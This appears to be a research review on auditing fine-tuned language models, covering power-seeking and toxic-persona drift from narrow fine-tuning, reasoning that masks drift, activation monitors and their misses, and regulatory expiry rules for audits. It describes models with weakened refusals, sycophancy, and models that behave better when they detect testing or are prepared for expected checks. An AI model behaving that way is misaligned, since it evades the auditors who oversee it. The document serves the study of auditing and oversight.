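In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) warn that an apparent gain from looking inside a model may only reflect weak questioning. They trained 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanation was missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the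 input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Harmless training also shifted the internal reading strongly. In Qwen, training only on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading by roughly double the extra shift that harmful advice caused. If the extra shift from fully harmful data is one unit, the correct-advice version is about 2 units from the original model, and the 75% version is about 2.7 units away, assuming it moved in the same direction. An auditor who has only the original and the updated model would see a large shift in both cases and could not tell which one was harmful. Comparing the updated model with a matched harmless version would let the auditor interpret the difference, but making that version requires the training data or a close substitute.

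This weakness matters less for certifying that decision logic is unchanged. The correct-advice version of Qwen had changed, although it was no more self-interested than the original. With reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower. An alarm would therefore have been correct as evidence of change, but not as evidence that the model had begun to seek power.

Two fully harmful Qwen versions trained with different seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking, so the 20% reading at a harmful share of 25% is barely above the variation between training runs. The harmlessness reading may be more sensitive. It had moved 23% of its full shift when 7.5% of the answers were harmful, and the two seeds differed by only 2%. Kaplan cautions that the harmlessness percentages are the noisiest because the full shift is small, and there was only one pair of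 seeds. More importantly, Kaplan did not test answers with reasoning off at harmful shares below 25%, so nobody knows whether asking the model questions would also have revealed the change at 7.5%.

### Why reasoning might hide the drift

With only 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, drift in the 75% version fell from 20.9 points to 4.7. Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly true.

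The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. This would explain why meaningless filler seemed to reduce drift. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, drift was 14.9 points, compared with 22.9 without filler. But the evidence that filler helps is weak, since only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

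Another possibility is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training. In the same experiment, the model's own reasoning reduced drift to 4.7 points, clearly a larger reduction than filler produced, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter. Kaplan also checked whether the model reached a self-interested conclusion in its reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer, which happened in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version.

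The third explanation is that reasoning pushes every version towards the top of the scale, where differences have less room to show. A rough calculation suggests that this is not enough to explain the small drift with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the odds of an aligned answer fell by a factor of 5.3, from about 7.2 to 1 in the 0% version to 1.35 to 1 in the 75% version. The same proportional fall with reasoning on would have cut the share of aligned answers from 96.6% to about 84%, a drift of 12 points, which is ten times what Kaplan measured. Even the smaller drift of 20.9 points from the later run would imply a drop of about 6 points with reasoning on.

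The first explanation is the easiest to test, by fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included. If it is correct, Kaplan's result may not apply to updates that train a model's reasoning directly. Turning on reasoning also doesn't correct every flaw. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and a Qwen model judge sources, and found that they overlooked impossible statistics whether reasoning was on or off. This doesn't contradict Kaplan's result, because the flaw did not come from narrow fine-tuning.

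Kaplan's study is also limited because both models are small, most versions come from a single training run, and the harmful data was planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviors can vary a lot with the training method and may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. No replication of Kaplan's study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. For now, the study is good evidence that reasoning can hide a change but weak evidence of how often this happens.

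### Do internals reveal a change before answers do?

Readings of a model's activations would be most useful if they revealed a problem before questioning the model could. Nghiem and colleagues tested this on 24 fine-tuning runs that made models misaligned, checking both the activations and the answers every ten training steps. Their monitor flagged the problem before the answers crossed the danger threshold in four runs, at the same check in 16, and after it in four. The monitor seldom gives advance warning, but it does avoid the need to question the model repeatedly.

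The same experiments partly address the problem of harmless drift. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and matched versions on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless version moved 72% as far as the dangerous one. But the monitor uses the pattern across seven traits as well as the distance, and it predicted only 21% as much misalignment for the harmless version. The monitor needs examples of harmful training to learn that pattern. When the researchers left the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data out of its training, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints.

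Wang and colleagues have better evidence of an early warning. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that is more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. When they mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially once 5% of the examples were incorrect. Their standard 44-prompt test detected no misalignment until 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was incorrect.

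Better questions might have found the problem just as early. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with harmless data, then asked their models to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data. Models gave misaligned answers to these prompts even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. When 20% was insecure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of these prompts, but to fewer than 0.4% of the same questions in their ordinary form. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model never gave a misaligned reply to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but it did 8.7% of the time when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip.

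The two studies used different harmless data, so the 5% figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the internal feature detected a change that suitable prompts could also expose. To find such prompts, an auditor without access to the activations would need to know or guess what the training data looked like.

Dubiński and colleagues' result also casts doubt on repairs made by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and prompts that resembled code still brought the misalignment back. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), training on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat left only one of six models visibly misaligned. The other five may have been harmless, or the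 evaluation may not have included the prompts that would have revealed their misalignment.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes the strongest claim for internal detection. Its method compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and filters out differences in style. It detected harmful medical advice that made up only 1% of the training data, while harmful text did not appear in the outputs until the share reached 7.5%. It also raised no alarm for two kinds of harmless training. However, the main tests used a model with half a billion parameters, and the output check used only 30 prompts. Finding no harmful replies to 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Kaplan's power-seeking reading, by contrast, had not changed at all at 7.5%. The methods and models differ too much to say which result is more typical.

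Internals can also stay the same while the answers change. Cao and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probe worked about as well on every version as on the original model, including one version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, it worked only 38% as well as on the original in a typical version with weakened refusals, compared with 87% where refusals had survived.

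An auditor who read only the first position would have found nothing wrong with any of the 84 damaged models. The second position is much better, but harmless changes affect it too. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse there after every fine-tune.

Internal tools have not beaten good questioning at identifying a model's hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent various tools for investigating their AuditBench models. The agent identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts. No tool that used activations did as well, although some helped with models trained on documents.

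Any of these comparisons could fail if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it does in ordinary use. They could also fail if someone hides a change by preparing the model for the checks an auditor is likely to run.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether answers are enough, researchers could start with a larger reasoning model and a set of real updates its provider was planning. Most of these may be harmless, so the researchers would add some harmful changes, mixed into varied training data to avoid leaving unusually clear traces. For each update, they would train a matched harmless version, and they would repeat the training with several random seeds. Some updates should include reasoning in the training examples, to test Kaplan's first explanation.

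Two teams with the same budget would then compare every version with the original, without knowing which ones had been trained on harmful data. One team could only send prompts, but could turn reasoning off and imitate the format of likely training data. The other could also read the weights and activations. Each team would predict how often each version gives an unacceptable answer to a withheld set of real requests, at every reasoning setting that customers can choose. The experiment should include at least 60 harmless versions, because a team that raised no false alarms on 60 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5%.

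If the team with internal access predicted the withheld results no better than the other team, auditors could rely on questioning the model, provided they can vary the settings. If the team with internal access correctly predicted harmful changes that the other team missed, an auditor would need access to the model's internals to certify a fine-tuned version.

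## When does an audit result expire?

Quantization, fine-tuning and serving changes can all make an audit result out of date, often without the auditor's knowledge, so the result needs an expiry rule. The rule can set a fixed period, require a new audit after certain kinds of change, or keep the result valid until a change exceeds limits agreed in advance. In November 2026, Facchini published a rare test of how well an audit result holds over time, repeating one audit after a year.

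### The same audit a year later

In Facchini's audit, a language model reads a pitch for a startup and a short profile of its founder, then decides whether to invest and how much. The founders differ only in gender, origin and university. Half attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged 216 profiles 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran six models on each of six different pitches in October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls over 13 months.

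By September 2026, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had stopped offering the DeepSeek model that Facchini had used there. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, so Facchini sent it the same prompts as the year before.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, or 0.47 standard deviations. A year later, the gap had fallen to €12,966, or 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage for French names over White American ones also fell, from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. When Facchini ran the test again five weeks later, the university gap was nearly unchanged at 0.38 standard deviations.

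The evidence of a change is strong only for the nine measured effects taken together (p = 0.005). None of the nine individually passed the stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent items. Facchini also can't say what caused the change. The 2025 records don't show which model answered, so OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

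Whether the 2025 result had expired depends on how much change the auditor would accept. Facchini's equivalence tests ruled out a change of 0.20 standard deviations in the university gap, but not one of 0.10. With a margin of 0.20, that finding and four of the other eight still held after a year, but none of the nine did with a margin of 0.10. Facchini had not planned these tests in advance, so there is no declared margin for choosing between these results.

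### A bias that many models share

Facchini explains the results with a theory of *evidence anchoring*. It distinguishes cases by whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a class of models, and by who controls changes to the model. A flaw from one faulty training run belongs to one model, while a bias that developers' models all pick up from similar training data belongs to a class, so a successor will probably have it too. When such a bias appears in a model that an outside provider controls, the bias persists but the evidence about it expires, because an audit measures one model on one date.

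If this is right, an auditor could test a provider's successive models and reach a finding that still holds after each one is replaced. The data fit the theory. All ten models that Facchini tested favored elite universities in every run of the original pitch. Across the six pitches, the bias was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

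But this is a fairly weak test of the theory. Facchini chose this bias because it was large and present in all the models, and had already collected the first two rounds of data before writing the hypothesis that it would persist. The prediction for the October pitches did come before the data, but it concerned new pitches, not later models. And even if the ten models were a random sample, up to 26% of similar models could lack the bias.

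The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. In October 2026, on the original pitch, the university gap ranged from 0.17 standard deviations for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The bias could also shift between the decision to fund and the amount given. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them €9,403 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

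Whether a gap has grown can also depend on the unit. From Mistral's old model to its new one, the gap rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell from €24,084 to €19,691, because the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor who reuses a limit for a new model has to specify whether it is in standard deviations or euros.

So a class-level finding works better as a warning than as a clearance. If ten models share a bias, an auditor can reasonably expect it in the eleventh, and being wrong means running an unnecessary test. But an auditor who clears the eleventh without testing it, because the first ten lacked a bias, may miss one that harms the people the model is used to judge.

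### What a fixed period can catch and a list can't

A rule that requires a new audit after listed changes works only if someone reports the changes. Facchini read the public documents and contracts of six companies and found that they promised at most six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Google promised no notice for its stable models. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months but gave three months for the models in the study. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

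It is easier to date a model's replacement than a change in how the model is served. Google's changelog states that on October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no document showing whether this happened to GPT-4.1 between the two audits.

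Facchini recommends that every response include the exact model version that produced it, and that audits follow model changes instead of a fixed schedule. These measures would catch model replacements, but they might not have caught the shift in Claude Fable 5.1's results. Its university gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although every response listed the same model name and Facchini's settings had not changed. This may have been a serving change or ordinary variation between runs, and one repeat per model is too few to tell which.

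The main advantage of a fixed period is that it doesn't depend on notice from the provider. Its weakness is that an update the day after an audit can go unexamined for the whole period. This is a real risk with a one-year period, given that Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring flagged suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints in little more than four months.

Agreed limits on how far the audited result can move address the question directly, but someone has to keep measuring, and the limits have to be wider than the model's normal variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's university gap went from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of a single run. That difference may be chance, but a limit of 0.10 on the change could trigger an alarm for such a model even if it had not been updated.

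### New York City: one year, whatever changes

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) bars employers from using a covered hiring tool more than a year after its last bias audit. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each group by sex, race and ethnicity, then divides it by the rate for the most selected group to get an *impact ratio*. If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview and the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8.

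The rules require neither evidence that the tool has stayed the same during the year nor a new audit if it changes. A vendor could fine-tune the model, compress it and move it to new serving software the day after the audit, and the employer could keep relying on the old result.

A new audit may describe an old model, because auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning results from the tool's past use. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guide for employers, says that the law sets no specific requirement for the period these data cover, though the published summary must explain their source. One example in the rules is an employer with three years of data. If the vendor had replaced the model a month before that employer's audit, about 35 of the 36 months of data would come from the previous model, and a large change in the impact ratio could be almost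 invisible in the total.

The law also requires no particular action if an audit finds a disparity, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Still, the yearly deadline makes sense for employers, who must make sure that an audit takes place but may have no way of knowing when a vendor changes its model.

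### The EU: a change that affects compliance

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system needs a new assessment depends on the effect of a change. The Act treats software that sorts CVs as high-risk, so such software will need a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets legal requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk management. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". These rules will apply to hiring systems from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes substantially, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law doesn't define how much change counts as substantial.

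CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper, explains that a substantial modification is a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

The definition's focus on effects is sensible, because the size of a weight diff or the number of bits per weight is a poor guide to which decisions will change. But it is circular, because a provider has to reassess compliance if a change has affected it, and often can't know whether it has without testing. The definition doesn't specify how much testing is enough for that first judgment, so a provider could rely on anything from a full repeat of the audit to a benchmark average that hides thousands of flips.

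CERRE gives several hiring examples in which it is unclear whether a change is a substantial modification. In one, an employer retrains its tool on the latest 12 months of applications, and performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. In a third, the employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist without changing any code or training data. The answer depends partly on which changes the provider anticipated in the original assessment. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

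Any of the three kinds of change could count in principle. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note on the European Commission's site, mentions a new operating system or software architecture as a change that may affect compliance. CERRE suggests that regulators publish a typology of changes, and its examples include fine-tuning, revised system prompts and reconfigured filters, but not quantization. In practice, changes are most likely to be missed when they look routine, or when an outside model provider makes them without telling the company that sells the hiring tool. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for such changes.

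### When a modified model becomes a new model

The EU has a separate test for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many hiring tools. The test is for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible as the provider of a new one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes the change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

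The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that fine-tuning by the original provider never produces a new model under the Commission's guidelines, however much compute it uses.

The Commission designed this threshold to allocate legal duties, and using it to decide whether an audit still applies would be a mistake. Training compute is a rough guide to how much a model could have learned, but Kaplan changed a model's willingness to seek power with only 6,000 training examples. Ordinary quantization and changes to how a model is served require no training.

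The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a test of sameness. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers only the most powerful models. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known differences from it that could foreseeably raise the risk.

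A lower benchmark score counts in the new model's favor because the test is meant to catch dangerous new capabilities, but an auditor of decision logic would treat a drop as a change too. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals without adding knowledge could leave the benchmark scores unchanged, and the model would then fail the test only if the developer knew about the weaker refusals. A compressed copy or a new serving setup could pass in the same way.

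### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest system of agreed limits. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

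For example, a plan might allow the maker of a tumor detector to retrain it on new scans, as long as the retrained detector still finds at least 92% of the tumors in a fixed test set. As in a good equivalence test, the limit is set before the result is known, and the manufacturer must do the measuring.

The protection depends on the tests in the plan. If the plan checks only the overall detection rate, an update could miss more tumors in younger patients and fewer in older ones and still pass. The plan could cover fine-tuning, quantization and serving changes, but if the device relied on another company's endpoint, the manufacturer might not know about a change and so couldn't test it.

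An approved change to one system can also make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and a second uses this estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The maker of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients, as a plan declared in advance allows. The second system now receives risk estimates unlike those it was validated on, so it may perform worse even though it has not changed and its own assessment still looks valid on paper.

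### What developers' own policies require

Anthropic and OpenAI also have rules about when to retest a model, but these concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one assessed. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The policy also required an assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months, so the timing now depends more on elapsed time.

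The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on listed changes. It covers new frontier models and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers deployment changes, such as releasing the weights, if they mean an earlier report no longer reasonably applies.

Both companies treat the absence of a large capability gain as the main evidence that an old assessment still holds. This is a reasonable way to decide when to repeat expensive tests for dangerous skills, but it can easily miss changes in decisions. Quantization usually makes a model slightly less capable, and a new system prompt can change whom a model rejects without making it more capable. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, which was a change in how it treated users rather than a jump in dangerous capability.

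### One update under every rule

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool built on an open model with 8 billion parameters. An audit finds that the tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, an impact ratio of 0.90. Two months later, the vendor trains a small LoRA adapter on 6,000 past applications of about 500 tokens each. It merges the adapter into the model's weights, compresses them to 4 bits and serves the new model under the old name. The tool still selects 50% of men but now only 38% of women, so the impact ratio is 0.76. The vendor tests only how often the tool agrees with human recruiters, and that hasn't changed.

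The table shows whether each rule would require a new assessment. The FDA row assumes the model is part of a medical device. The rows for the Code of Practice, Anthropic and OpenAI assume a leading developer made the same kind of update to one of its own models. The AI Act row assumes the high-risk rules already apply.

| Rule | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Not for another ten months | Only the date of the last audit matters |
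| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | It should, unless the vendor planned for the update | The vendor's own test gives no sign that compliance is affected |
| Commission's compute threshold | No | The training is far too small |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | Benchmark scores have not risen, and nobody knows of a relevant difference |
| FDA change control plan | Only if the update is outside the plan or fails its tests | A plan that tests only overall accuracy would let it through |
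| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Not by itself | It would count towards six months of accumulated changes |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Probably not | There is no large gain in capability |

The update falls furthest short of the compute threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 3 million tokens would take 6 × 8 billion × 3 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the vendor doesn't know the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³, which is about 230,000 times as much.

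Fine-tuning and compressing a model together creates a further problem, because the vendor may have tested the fine-tuned model before compressing it. Suppose the LoRA moves a weight by 0.001 and the 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1, as in the earlier example. About 99% of such weights round to the same level as they would have without the fine-tuning. The other 1% move by a full step, which is 100 times the intended change. The 4-bit model therefore contains a much coarser version of the fine-tuning than the one the vendor tested. Keeping the LoRA at 16 bits in a separate file beside a 4-bit base model produces a third version, and a test of one version doesn't automatically apply to the others.

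Repeating the audit's measurement would catch the update with little computation. If 18% of the women's results flip between versions, as in Kaya's tests of 4-bit models, running about 290 women's applications through both versions would give an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point fall. Showing equivalence within two points would take about 3,850 applications, which is still fewer than the 5,400 calls Facchini used for a single run.

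Because these checks are fairly cheap, the three kinds of rule can be used together. A vendor could repeat the measurement after every change it knows about, and once a month in case its model provider has made an unannounced change. The audit result would stand for as long as the selection rates stayed within the declared margin. The AI Act and the FDA's system both allow this, because a provider can write the measurement, the margin and the schedule into its original assessment or plan. New York City would need to change its rules, and should also require auditors to use data from the version now in service.
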